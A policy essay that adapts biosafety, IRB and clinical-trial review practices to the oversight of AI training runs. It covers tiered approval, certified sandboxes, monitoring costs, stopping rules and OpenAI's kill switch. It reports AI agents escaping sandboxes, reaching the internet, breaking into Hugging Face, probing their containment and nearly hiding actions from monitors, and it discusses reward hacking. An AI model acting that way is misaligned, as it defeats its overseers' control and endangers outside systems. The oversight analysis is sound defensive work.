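The NIH guidelines have six categories of experiment, but for most researchers they amount to three rules. Some experiments must wait for approval, some can start once they are registered, and some can start without registration. A project with genetically altered mice could fall under any of the three. A biologist who wants to create a strain that needs level 2 containment must first get her biosafety committee's approval. If the new strain needs only level 1, the lowest, she can begin as soon as she registers it. If she buys the mice from a supplier, she doesn't have to register them.

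Starting on notice means that work may begin once someone registers it, or after a fixed period, unless a reviewer objects. Registering and starting on the same day is one form of this. The biologist files the same kind of document as the microbiologist with the glowing *Salmonella*, and the committee must still review and approve it, but the biologist can work in the meantime. NIH also allows this for any covered experiment that its other lists leave out, which is reasonable only because those lists already name most of the dangerous work.

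Work with DNA that never enters a cell is also exempt. The University of Richmond's *NIH Section III designations* lists most work with K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, as exempt.

NIH sorts experiments by facts a researcher can usually look up before starting, such as how dangerous the microbe is and what the inserted gene makes. If the gene makes a toxin with a median lethal dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, both NIH and the committee must approve the experiment. Quantity can matter too, since growing more than 10 liters of a culture generally requires approval.

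A researcher decides which risk category her experiment falls into, but neither she nor a committee can exempt a new class of experiment by deciding that it poses no significant risk. Only the NIH director can do that, after public comment, according to *Exempt Experiment FAQs* (2017). The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) says that a researcher who isn't sure which category applies should register the work.

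Some universities are stricter than NIH. Kennesaw State University's *Classification Summary Page for NIH Guidelines* (2021) lists registration as required even for exempt experiments, and the University of Richmond requires committee approval for them. So a biologist at Richmond may have to wait for permission to do an experiment that NIH would let her start immediately.

### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 would change

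NIH began rewriting these rules in September 2025 and published a draft policy in August 2026. The current guidelines stay in force until the new policy takes effect, six months after NIH publishes the final version.

According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the draft would end the practice of starting on notice and require approval before any research that the policy covers begins. The riskiest work would need approval from both NIH and the biosafety committee, and most other work from the committee alone. One committee member or a small group of members could approve listed kinds of lower-risk work. They could pass a difficult case to the full committee and would have to report every approval to it.

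The draft would speed up some experiments and delay others. A biologist who wants to make zebrafish glow, at the lowest level of containment, now needs the full committee's approval. Under the draft, she would need only one member's. If she wants to make mice glow at the same level, she can now start when she registers, but under the draft she would have to wait for one member's approval. Genetically modified plants would no longer need review under the policy.

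The draft's lists are also open to dispute. NIH would let one committee member approve work with plasmids (small rings of DNA) that carry a "reporter" gene, such as the gene for a glowing protein. But work with genetically modified microbes that can make people ill would generally go to the full committee. The microbiologist's *Salmonella* seems to fit both descriptions.

A separate policy, released in July, ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means making pathogens more harmful, regardless of a biosafety committee's view (Baer, 2026, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*). Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, counts seven banned categories and notes that borderline research will be overseen case by case. The policy doesn't change the NIH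 categories for other work.

### When silence counts as permission

Drug regulators let trials start on notice, but only after a wait. A company that wants to test a new drug in people sends the FDA an application describing the drug and the planned trial. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency orders a clinical hold. The FDA can also let the trial start sooner.

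WCG's *Can a Protocol Get IRB Approval During the 30-Day IND Waiting Period* explains that companies don't usually get a letter telling them to go ahead. They take the absence of a hold as permission. The trial still needs IRB approval, so the FDA's rule doesn't replace committee review.

The FDA can order a hold if the trial would expose participants to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators aren't qualified, or if the application leaves out information needed to judge the risks. A company therefore can't start a trial by sending an incomplete application and waiting 30 days. After a hold, the trial can't go ahead until the FDA answers the company's complete response, even if the agency takes longer than the 30 days it is supposed to. The FDA can also put a hold on a trial that is already under way.

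Overworked reviewers delay research under prior approval, but under the FDA's deadline they may let a dangerous trial begin. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* acknowledges that the process "gives reviewers little time to decide". An AI company that adopted a deadline would therefore need enough reviewers to read every notice in time.

The deadline would also have to be much shorter. Thirty days is longer than Boston University's median for full-board review, and waiting that long before every four-hour run would make the work take 181 times as long. With a one-hour deadline, the work would take 1.25 times as long, but someone would have to be on duty day and night to read the notices.

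NIH's version has no waiting period, but it would work less well for short runs than for mouse experiments. If the committee takes three weeks to look at the biologist's registration, she will probably still be working with the animals and can stop if it objects. A four-hour run will have finished long before anyone reviews it. The reviewer could stop later runs of the same kind but couldn't undo what the first one did. A company should therefore let a run start on notice only if it could accept the worst that the run is likely to do.

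### One reviewer in place of a committee

Animal experiments can be reviewed without waiting for a meeting in a different way. In the United States, an institutional animal care and use committee reviews federally funded research on live vertebrates, and it can assign a proposal to a single member. Under NIH's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Animal Activities* (2026), which covers NIH's own laboratories, every member can see the proposal and ask for the full committee to review it. If nobody asks, the chair can choose one or more qualified members to review it.

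The designated member can approve the proposal, require changes or send it to the full committee, but can't reject it. The research still has to wait for a decision. According to OLAW's *Guidance to IACUCs Regarding Use of Designated Member Review* (2009), an institution must report any animal work done before approval as serious noncompliance. Some institutions once let researchers begin before every member had a chance to request full review. OPRR, the federal office then in charge, objected that the practice removed an important safeguard for the animals.

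An AI company could use the same arrangement for a hacking evaluation. One expert could review it the same day, and colleagues on other teams could ask for a fuller review if they were worried. Their right to ask would be useful when the only available expert works closely with the team that wants to run the evaluation.

NIH also sorts changes to approved animal research by how much judgment they need:

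- A change of species, or one that causes more pain, goes to the full committee or a designated member.
- A veterinarian can agree to a new anesthetic if it fits guidance that the committee has already approved, such as a list of drugs and doses.
- An office can allow more animals, up to a limit that the committee has set.
- A researcher who wants to use fewer animals doesn't have to tell anyone.

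A security engineer at an AI company could do a job like the veterinarian's. If a team wanted to move its runs to a new sandbox, the engineer could check whether the sandbox matched a design the committee had approved, and refer the move to the committee if it didn't.

### Exempt studies that still wait

A lower risk category saves researchers little time if they have to wait for an office to confirm it. At the VA hospital, exempt studies were reviewed almost no faster than expedited ones, and at Boston University the median review took two days longer for exempt studies. Boston University finished three-quarters of its expedited reviews within 11 days but took 17 days to finish three-quarters of its exempt ones. The researchers didn't cause this delay, because none of the 81 exempt studies spent a day back with its investigator.

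Exemption can save more time than this. It did at UT Southwestern, though exempt studies there still typically took more than a week. The biologist who buys her mice doesn't wait at all, because she applies NIH's rule herself.

For short experiments, who sorts them and how quickly matters more than what the categories are called. AI researchers could sort their own runs, but they would have a reason to pick the category that lets them start immediately. The software that launches the runs could instead read their settings and sort them in about a second. This would be safer than relying on written descriptions, particularly when an AI agent launches hundreds of runs and also writes the descriptions.

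### Features that could decide which runs wait

Software can sort runs only by features that it can check, and no single feature is enough. The table compares four candidates.

| Feature | How a company could check it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (the amount of computation used in training) | Software calculates it from the settings | Evaluations, and brief fine-tuning of a powerful model |
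| Measured capability | Staff test each model, and its runs inherit the result | Abilities that nobody tested, and gains made during the run |
| Tool and network access | Software reads the permissions and tries to reach the internet | Unknown flaws in the sandbox, and models that become dangerous only in later use |
| Hazardous subject matter | A person or an AI model reads the tasks and data | Dangerous behavior learned from ordinary tasks |

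Training compute is the easiest to check. A common approximation multiplies the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. Training a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights on 5 million tokens takes only 3 × 10¹⁹, a quarter as much, though the larger model may be far more dangerous. A company could correct for this by adding the compute used to train the starting model. The total would be a rough guide to capability, and it would also cover evaluations, which involve no training of their own.

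Measuring a model's capability directly is better in principle, but testing it properly can take longer than many of the runs a company wants to sort. Testing is practical if the company tests each model once and applies the result to every run that uses it. Low scores can also be misleading, because a model may do better with different instructions or tools.

Anthropic's incidents showed that checking access requires testing the connection as well as reading the form. But access alone is too broad a reason to hold a run. Almost any model that learns to program needs to run code, so a company that held every run with tools would hold a large share of its routine work.

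Subject matter is the hardest to define. Programming tasks have no measure of danger comparable to a toxin's lethal dose, and finding a security flaw to fix it can involve the same work as finding one to break in. Categories can be vague in biology too. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favor tighter regulation fear that the wording of the July policy could confuse people about which studies it covers.

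That policy also shows how a list of subjects can leave out AI work. Wain-Hobson reads it as excluding purely computational research in most cases. If a researcher used an AI model to design a more dangerous virus, the policy might not apply until someone made the virus.

A workable rule would combine several features, as OpenAI's monitoring requirement does with capability and tool use. A company could sort its runs as follows:

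- **Wait for review:** runs that use one of the company's most capable models and also involve an outside connection, tasks that teach or test attacks, or switched-off safeguards. Frontier training runs would wait too, as would any run that trains a model to help make dangerous pathogens.
- **Start on notice:** runs that use a highly capable model for unfamiliar but apparently harmless tasks in a sandbox, and runs that give a weaker model access to the internet.
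- **Exempt:** runs that use a weaker model on ordinary tasks with no outside connection, and runs that use a stronger one only in certified environments of a familiar kind.

The company would also need a default for runs that fit none of these descriptions. NIH now lets unlisted experiments start on notice, but it has had decades to list the dangerous ones. For AI, a safer default would be to hold unlisted runs that use a highly capable model and let the others start on notice.

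### A thousand runs a week

Suppose a company starts 1,000 runs a week that no existing approval covers. The invented numbers in this table illustrate how sorting would affect the staff time spent on review.

| Category | Runs | Staff time per run | Total staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 970 | None | None |
| Started on notice | 25 | Half an hour | 12.5 hours |
| Reviewed first | 5 | 8 hours | 40 hours |
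| **All runs** | **1,000** | | **52.5 hours** |

One person working full time could do most of this. Reviewing all 1,000 runs for eight hours each would take 8,000 hours a week, or 200 people working 40 hours each.

The total depends mostly on how many runs the software holds for review. If it held 50 instead of 5 and exempted 45 fewer, the total would rise to 412.5 hours. The eight hours per run cover a single designated reviewer. If five committee members each spent eight hours on each of the five runs, the total would be 212.5 hours.

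Confirming exemptions by hand would take about as much time as using those committees. Ten minutes on each of the 970 exempt runs comes to about 162 hours, which would roughly quadruple the original total. Researchers would also have to wait for someone to confirm their exemptions, as they do at Boston University.

If each of the five reviewed runs waited two days for a decision, the average wait across all 1,000 runs would be only about 14 minutes. But the whole delay would fall on a few teams. A team that tests whether new models can hack into computers might wait for nearly every run, even though the company needs its results to judge how dangerous the models are.

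Growth could also undo the savings. If AI agents raised the number of runs to 100,000 a week in the same proportions, review would take 5,250 hours a week, the work of about 131 full-time people. The company would then have to let one notice or review cover many similar runs.

### A hazardous run marked exempt

If the software holds a harmless run, the company loses a day of a reviewer's time and the team has to wait. If it exempts a hazardous run, the run starts before any reviewer sees it, so better reviewers wouldn't help. The software could exempt a hazardous run because the settings are wrong, the rule leaves out something important, or the model becomes more capable during training. A researcher might also split a large run into several small ones to stay below a limit.

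A company can use the costs of both kinds of error to decide which runs to hold. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing a run, *H* the cost of the harm if a hazardous run goes ahead, and *q* the chance that a reviewer would stop such a run. Review is worthwhile if the chance *p* that the run is hazardous satisfies

*p* > *c*/(*qH*)

Suppose that a review takes 8 hours, that an incident does harm equivalent to losing 6,000 hours of work, and that reviewers would stop half of the hazardous runs. Review is worthwhile if the chance that a run is hazardous is more than 8/(0.5 × 6,000), or 1 in 375. About 1 in 23,500 of the evaluation runs that Anthropic first checked had gone wrong, so on these figures it wouldn't have been worth reviewing them all. But if the company could have used some feature to identify runs with a hundred times the average risk, those would have been worth reviewing. The estimate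 of an incident's harm should include harm to outsiders, and if that harm could be very large, the company should review runs with a much smaller chance of going wrong.

Auditors could look for mistakes by reading some of the exempt runs afterwards. If one of the 970 is hazardous and they pick 50 at random, they have about a 5% chance of including it. If the software makes the same mistake every week, they would need about 13 weeks for an even chance of finding it. At half an hour per run, the audits would take 25 hours a week, nearly half the time spent on all other reviewing. They could improve their chances by picking runs with warning signs, such as unexpected network traffic, but they should still read some at random in case a hazard leaves no such signs.

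An audit can help the company correct its sorting rule, but it comes too late to prevent harm from the run that revealed the mistake. To prevent that harm, the company has to rely on containment and on monitoring while the model is running.

Researchers also need a reason to describe their runs accurately. If an institution breaks the biosafety rules, NIH can require it to get prior NIH approval for any or all of its recombinant-DNA projects. An AI company could similarly withdraw exemptions from a team that misdescribed its runs. This would deter a team that depends on four-hour runs, because even a one-day wait before each run would make its work take seven times as long.

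## Certified containment, monitoring and stopping rules

A company that lets most runs start without review needs a safeguard in case its software exempts a hazardous one. Biologists rely on laboratories that their institutions equip to contain dangerous microbes before any are brought in. Doctors running a clinical trial rely on monitors who watch the results and can recommend stopping early. Neither safeguard makes each experiment wait for review. In 2026 OpenAI introduced versions of both for its most capable models and published some figures on their cost.

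### Laboratories built for a class of microbe

The standard US manual on laboratory safety is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with NIH. It sets out four biosafety levels, each combining building features, equipment and working practices. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) also lists four matching levels for laboratories that keep animals. The level 2 details in this table come from *Biosafety Level 2 Criteria*, which follows the manual's previous edition.

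| Level | Typical microbes | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ones not known to make healthy adults ill, such as K-12 *E. coli* | Ordinary benches, a sink and basic hygiene |
| 2 | Moderate hazards, such as *Salmonella* | Staff trained to handle pathogens, restricted access, and enclosed cabinets for work that creates splashes or infectious droplets |
| 3 | Ones that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | Two sets of doors, and air that flows from the corridor into the laboratory |
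| 4 | Often fatal ones with few treatments, such as Ebola | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply |

Once the microbiologist has a level 2 laboratory, she can do hundreds of experiments with her glowing *Salmonella* there, and a colleague can study a different level 2 bacterium at the next bench. The colleague still needs the biosafety committee's approval for his project, but the committee already knows the room, so it can concentrate on the new organism.

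Laboratories that handle the most dangerous microbes need repeated inspections. Michigan State University tells its staff that the current manual calls for tests of level 3 and level 4 facilities every year and after any significant modification. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, has a checklist for level 3 laboratories that includes whether the laboratory has confirmed, initially and at least once a year, that its airflow detectors match the actual airflow. A detector could show air flowing inward while a faulty fan pushed it into the corridor.

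Suppose a laboratory closes for two weeks a year for these tests. Everyone who works there loses about 4% of the year, so the slowdown factor *S* is 365/351, or about 1.04. This factor is the same whether experiments take a day or three months, because the delay depends on the laboratory's schedule and not on the number of experiments.

### Computing environments that host many runs

A company could certify computing environments the same way. OpenAI now applies its strictest security to work involving Astra and to all other hacking-related work, much as biologists need a higher-level laboratory for more dangerous microbes. In November 2026 OpenAI said that, given the current state of the field, the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access. A model can still learn to search the web by training on a stored copy.

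OpenAI also requires a safety case for research jobs in which a model acts as an agent. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that software then checks whether a job is still authorized each time the job needs output from a model. If one safety case covers many jobs, researchers can start most of them without waiting for a person, but they would have to wait again if every four-hour run needed a new safety case.

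Yearly testing would be too infrequent for these environments, because engineers may change a computing system several times a day, while a laboratory's walls and fans stay the same for years. OpenAI's models have also looked for gaps in their containment, which bacteria don't do. OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that these teams found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed before training resumed on October 1.

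OpenAI hasn't said how much this containment cost to build, but it said in August that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. That figure measures how much other work stopped, and we can't convert it into a cost without knowing how long the sprint lasted.

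The staff time per run depends on how many runs use the environment. Suppose a company's staff spend 100,000 hours building one. If the environment hosts 1,000 runs, that is 100 hours per run, far more than an eight-hour review. The figure falls to eight hours after 12,500 runs, which a company starting 1,000 runs a week would reach in about 13 weeks. Maintenance and testing would add to the total. A small laboratory with a few dozen hazardous runs a year might do better to have people review each one, or to rent an environment that somebody else has certified.

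### A board that watches the results

Many large clinical trials have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of doctors and statisticians who don't work on the trial. They meet at planned times to examine the results so far, including which patients got the drug and which got a placebo. The trial's own doctors usually don't see how the two groups compare, because knowing this could change how they treat patients. The board can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. Doctors usually keep enrolling and treating patients while the board deliberates, so its meetings need not delay the trial.

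A drug can seem to work early in a trial by chance, and the more often the monitoring board checks the results, the more likely it is to be misled. The trial's statisticians therefore set a stopping boundary in advance, which defines how strong the evidence must be at each check for the board to stop the trial.

Suppose a trial will compare a new heart drug with a placebo in 3,000 patients. The board will look at the deaths once, when 750 patients in each group have finished, and the statisticians will analyze them again at the end. At each look they calculate

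*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*) × 2/*m*)

*a* is the share of placebo patients who died, *b* is the share of drug patients who died, *p* is the share of all patients who died, and *m* is the number of patients in each group. The top line is the difference in death rates between the groups, and the bottom line is roughly how large a difference chance alone tends to produce.

If the drug does nothing, *z* will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. If the statisticians used 1.96 as the boundary at both looks, the chance of a false result at either would rise to about 8%. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a rule that keeps that chance at 5%. With two equally spaced looks, it requires a *z* of about 2.80 at the halfway point and 1.98 at the end.

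Suppose that by the halfway point, 56 patients on the placebo and 30 on the drug have died. These are 7.5% and 4.0% of their groups, and *z* is 2.89. That is above the boundary of 2.80, so the board would normally recommend stopping the trial and offering everyone the drug. If 47 placebo patients had died instead, *z* would be 1.99. That would be significant in a trial with only one analysis, but it is well below 2.80, so the trial would continue.

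The same gap in the other direction, with 47 deaths on the drug and 30 on the placebo, might be enough to stop the trial. Boards often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because more patients could die before there is proof. Members also use their judgment rather than following the boundary mechanically.

To keep the same chance of detecting a real benefit, a trial that checks its results once, halfway through, under O'Brien and Fleming's rule needs less than 1% more patients than a trial that checks them only at the end.

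### Stopping rules for a training run

A developer could set a similar boundary for reward hacking. While a model trains, software could sample its completed tasks and estimate how often the model cheats. The team would agree beforehand to halt the run if the rate crossed the boundary, so nobody would have to make that decision with weeks of expensive training at stake. Since software can check the rate every hour, the boundary would have to allow for hundreds of checks instead of two.

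For some events, such as a model getting out of its sandbox, the team should stop the run the first time it happens, without testing whether it happens more often than chance would predict. The difficulty is deciding quickly whether an alert is real. Suppose a company starts 1,000 runs a week and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. If staff need half an hour to clear each false alert, they spend five hours a week on this. At 100,000 runs a week they would spend 500 hours, and pauses would become common unless the company hired more people or reduced the false alert rate.

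A trial's monitoring board is also independent of the people who want the trial to finish. At OpenAI, the most serious alerts go to the company's own safety, security and research teams. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest RL run. That lets outsiders see the work while it is under way, but an assessor who writes a report has less influence over a run than a monitoring board has over a trial. If the board advised stopping the trial, the sponsor would find that advice hard to ignore.

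### Reporting accidents

Biologists also have to report what goes wrong. According to the NIH Office of Science Policy's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022), an institution has 30 days to report significant problems, violations of the recombinant-DNA guidelines, and significant research-related accidents or illnesses. Spills or accidents in a level 2 laboratory need an immediate report if they clearly exposed someone. In a level 3 or level 4 laboratory, an accident needs an immediate report if it may have exposed someone.

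If the microbiologist pricks her finger with a needle containing altered *Salmonella*, her university must tell NIH at once, but it has 30 days to report unregistered work she discovers she has been doing. Boston University's *Incident Reporting Requirements for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* sets the same deadlines for reporting to the city's public health commission, so an authority responsible for people living nearby also learns of accidents.

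Reporting imposes almost no burden on experiments that go well. But a 30-day deadline would be too long for many AI experiments, since a researcher could finish 180 four-hour runs in that time, all with the same faulty setting. An AI company could make its rule stricter as the hazard increases, as NIH does. Staff would report at once if a weaker model had reached an outside system, or if one of the most capable models might have.

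Any such rule needs a clear definition of an incident. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. California's attorney general, who is suing the company, alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The first figure is a count of organizations and the second a count of alleged incidents, and neither can show whether incidents are becoming more common. A duty to report also doesn't help until someone notices the incident, and Anthropic took seven months to find one.

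### How quickly OpenAI can stop a run

In August, OpenAI published two time limits, one for its monitoring system to raise an alert and one for staff to respond to the most serious alerts. In November it added a third, on how long the final step takes. Each limit is measured from a different starting point.

| Step | Time | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| The system alerts staff | 30 minutes (target) | When monitoring picks up worrying activity |
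| Staff pause the work unless they can show that the alert is false | 30 minutes | When the most serious kind of alert reaches them |
| The model stops producing output | 35 seconds at most | When the control system receives the order to stop |

Together these allow a little over an hour from the first sign of trouble. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the system behind the 35-second limit, says the system covers every research job that uses a model's output. Raj reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If the system fails, it blocks all such output, so an outage could hold up much of the company's research at once.

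OpenAI's record so far is mixed. In September, a model in training reached the internet despite the ban. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was faster than the target. But the run should have stopped automatically and didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

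The whole response therefore took nearly three hours, most of it after a person knew about the problem. OpenAI announced its 35-second system about seven weeks later. The system would have carried out a stop order much faster, but it can't shorten the time people spend deciding whether to give one.

Restarting took even longer. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after this incident. A company estimating the cost of monitoring should include the work it loses after real alerts as well as the cost of running the monitors.

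### A surcharge compared with a wait

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies considerably between workloads. Inference compute is the computation a model uses to produce output, as opposed to the computation that adjusts its weights. RL runs and evaluations both use a lot of it.

If a company paid the 20% surcharge on all its computing, the same budget would buy 83% as many runs as before. OpenAI's loss should be smaller because it monitors only part of its computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't say what part. If the surcharge applied to half of a company's computing, the same budget would buy 91% as many runs.

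A wait, by contrast, slows a researcher's own line of research, even if other people use her computers in the meantime. In four weeks, a researcher who starts each four-hour run as soon as the last one ends can complete 168 of them. If she has to wait a day before each run, she can complete only 24, so her research advances one-seventh as fast.

The comparison gives a different result for long runs. The table shows how much work can still be done under each rule, measured in runs per dollar for the surcharge and in successive runs within a fixed time for the waits.

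| Rule | Four-hour runs | 60-day runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% surcharge on all computing | 83% | 83% |
| One-day wait before each run | 14% | 98% |
| 22-day wait before each run | 0.8% | 73% |

A wait of length *D* takes a smaller share than the surcharge only if *D* is less than a fifth of the run's length *T*. A one-day wait meets that condition only for runs longer than five days, and a four-hour run would need a wait of under 48 minutes. On these figures, monitoring is a much smaller burden than advance review for small experiments, while for a frontier training run, a day or even a week of advance review is proportionally a smaller burden than monitoring. Neither replaces the other for a run of that size, because a reviewer can question the plan and a monitor can catch behavior that the plan didn't predict.

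A company can also make up for a surcharge by spending more. If it has $1 billion of computing to monitor, another $200 million would let it do as much research as before, provided it can get the chips. This is easier for a rich company than for a university group with a fixed allocation of computers. Hiring more reviewers can shorten a wait, but the researcher still lacks the result she needs to choose her next run while she waits.

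The 20% is a developer's own early estimate, and it may not last. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, thinks monitoring is becoming harder as models improve. If he is right, a company may have to spend more to keep the same protection or accept less of it.

### When stopping is too late

Outsiders have verified little about how well these safeguards work. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of the stopping system, how often it has used the system, or how many false alerts have led it to intervene. METR and Redwood Research examined the monitoring and found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses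 that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

Certified barriers fail in biology too. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a licensed high-containment site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The September failure was more troubling for OpenAI because its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the internet.

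Even a perfect monitor helps only if there is time to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the run before the model does lasting harm. OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack with its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. In the real incident, the agents didn't break into Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point. Staff could have taken three hours, as they did in September, and still had time to stop the agents. The replay is a favorable test, though, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it built the monitors.

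Other harms happen faster. The harmful software that Claude published reached 15 outside systems in about an hour, so a response that took the full hour OpenAI allows would have come too late for most or all of them. If a model copies private data to a public website, the damage may take only seconds.

A company can use these times to decide which runs may rely on monitoring. If a run's worst harm would take days to happen, as with a model that gradually learns to cheat in a sealed sandbox, a one-hour response is fast enough and the run can start at once. If a run could do serious harm within minutes, someone should examine its containment before it starts.

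## Committee review of the largest training runs

Having several people read a plan, question it and vote on it is the slowest kind of review, so it is practical only for long, infrequent runs such as frontier training runs. A committee with so few cases could also work faster than most IRBs, because much of the time an IRB takes comes from how it organizes its work.

### Approving a study during the meeting

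At the Medical College of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, IRB review used to take 70.6 days, even though staff checked applications before the board saw them. Small corrections accounted for some of that time. Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%* gives the example of an application that says a study will enroll 30 people when its consent form says 40. The board would approve the study on condition that the researchers fixed the number within a week. The IRB then had to process the change, so one wrong number could add a week or two.

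The college began inviting researchers to the meeting. The investigator and a colleague answer the board's questions, then go to a computer across the room and correct the application while the meeting continues. The board gets a text message when they finish and approves the study immediately. If a trial has a sponsor, the sponsor's staff must be available by phone to agree to changes. Relias Media reports that turnaround fell to 20 days, a 71% reduction, and averaged 18 days in 2019. Each of these reviews adds three to ten minutes to the meeting.

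Board members also catch problems that the office misses. In one trial, the researchers planned to cover the IV bag to hide which treatment a patient was getting. A pharmacist on the board pointed out that the drug came in a bottle, and the researchers agreed on a solution with the board before leaving.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. *The Real-Time IRB* (Spellecy, Eve and colleagues, 2018) reported a 40% reduction in the time from submission to final approval. Pearce's figures for the same program amount to a 70% reduction. Relias Media's number includes reviews that came too late for the 2018 paper, which may explain part of the difference.

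According to the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Real-time IRB Experiment*, researchers also nominated themselves for the new process rather than being assigned to it at random. To qualify, they needed at least three protocols in the previous two years that the board had approved at the first meeting, with or without changes. These experienced teams would probably have waited less than average anyway. The college also aimed to put their studies before a board within 14 to 20 days, so some of the gain may have come from an early place on the agenda. Each meeting has room for only one real-time review.

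The Medical College of Wisconsin still offers real-time IRB review, but its *Eligibility and Expectations for Real-Time IRB Review* (2026) limits the process to studies that a department considers a priority. Researchers must also finish any reviews by other offices beforehand, so the measured review time may leave out part of the wait.

Inviting researchers may not be enough alone. Relias Media's *Study analyzes impact of investigator attendance on IRB review efficiency* describes a comparison that found no apparent difference in efficiency between boards that invited investigators and boards that didn't. Wisconsin combined the invitation with an early date and a computer in the room.

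Dutch committees reviewed COVID-19 studies much faster than they had reviewed ordinary studies before the pandemic. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* compares 28 COVID-19 studies with 443 ordinary studies from the same months a year earlier. The median time from complete submission to decision was 10.5 days for the COVID-19 studies and 98 days for the others. The committees' own part of that time was 8 days for the COVID-19 studies and 50 for the others. The committees still turned down two of the COVID-19 studies, while they turned down none of the ordinary ones.

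Committees can prioritize 28 studies in an emergency, but not every study they review. A company with only a few frontier runs a year could treat each one as urgent.

### Delays that a company need not copy

Many committees meet on a fixed schedule. At Mahidol University, each panel meets once a month, according to *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* A fixed schedule suits a panel with a steady supply of protocols from many departments. But a company knows months ahead when it will start its next frontier run, so it can ask its reviewers to keep that week free.

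Several boards may also review the same study. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two protocols submitted to many IRBs. The boards made 34 decisions, and none objected to either study. The median response took 38.5 days, and the slowest took 130. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* reports that 13 of the 14 boards in the STAR-2 study carried out their own reviews. Twelve boards used expedited review and two held full meetings. Eleven sites required documented consent and three didn't.

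A second reader can catch a mistake, and a board may improve a study before approving it. But a company that trains a model on its own computers doesn't need a separate review at every data center. Duplication could still arise if the company's committee, its outside assessors and several US states each asked for different documents about the same run. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, gives OpenAI's position that states should converge on common safeguards until Congress passes a national law.

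IRBs review continuing trials every year, even if nothing about the trial has changed. Most frontier training runs would finish before a yearly review came due, and the review date has little to do with the risk. A committee would have better reason to review a run again if the model's test scores jumped or a barrier in the plan turned out not to work.

### A review tied to research money

A committee needs some way to make researchers wait for its decision. Federal regulations give IRBs this power, but the Stanford panel had no such backing, so Bernstein and colleagues tied its review to grants.

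Researchers added a short statement to their grant proposals. They named the most serious risks to society and the principles they would follow to reduce them, and explained how they had applied those principles in the design. For example, a team might want to use reinforcement learning to reduce a university's dropout rate. The software could learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to leave. The team could then recruit a colleague who studies disadvantaged communities and test whether the software works equally well for different groups.

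The institute first judged the proposals' scientific merit and sent the ethics panel only the ones it hoped to fund, so the panel didn't spend time on projects that would never happen. The panel then raised further risks, suggested collaborators and, where necessary, discussed the project with the researchers several times. The institute released the money once the panel had made its recommendation. The panel could advise against funding a project, but the institute made the final decision.

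More than half of the researchers surveyed said the review had influenced their design, and all said they would go through it again. Many wanted more guidance on how to think about the risks. People from outside the panel and the funding program conducted the follow-up interviews, which probably made it easier for researchers to be frank.

These are researchers' own opinions after one year at one university, and they don't show whether the review prevented any harm.

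Managers at a company already decide which team gets thousands of chips for two months. They could withhold the chips until a committee has reviewed the team's plan, as Stanford did with grants. A team would find it hard to get around this rule because it couldn't start a frontier run on the few machines it can use without permission. The managers could still overrule the committee, as the institute could at Stanford.

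### OpenAI's safety cases for training

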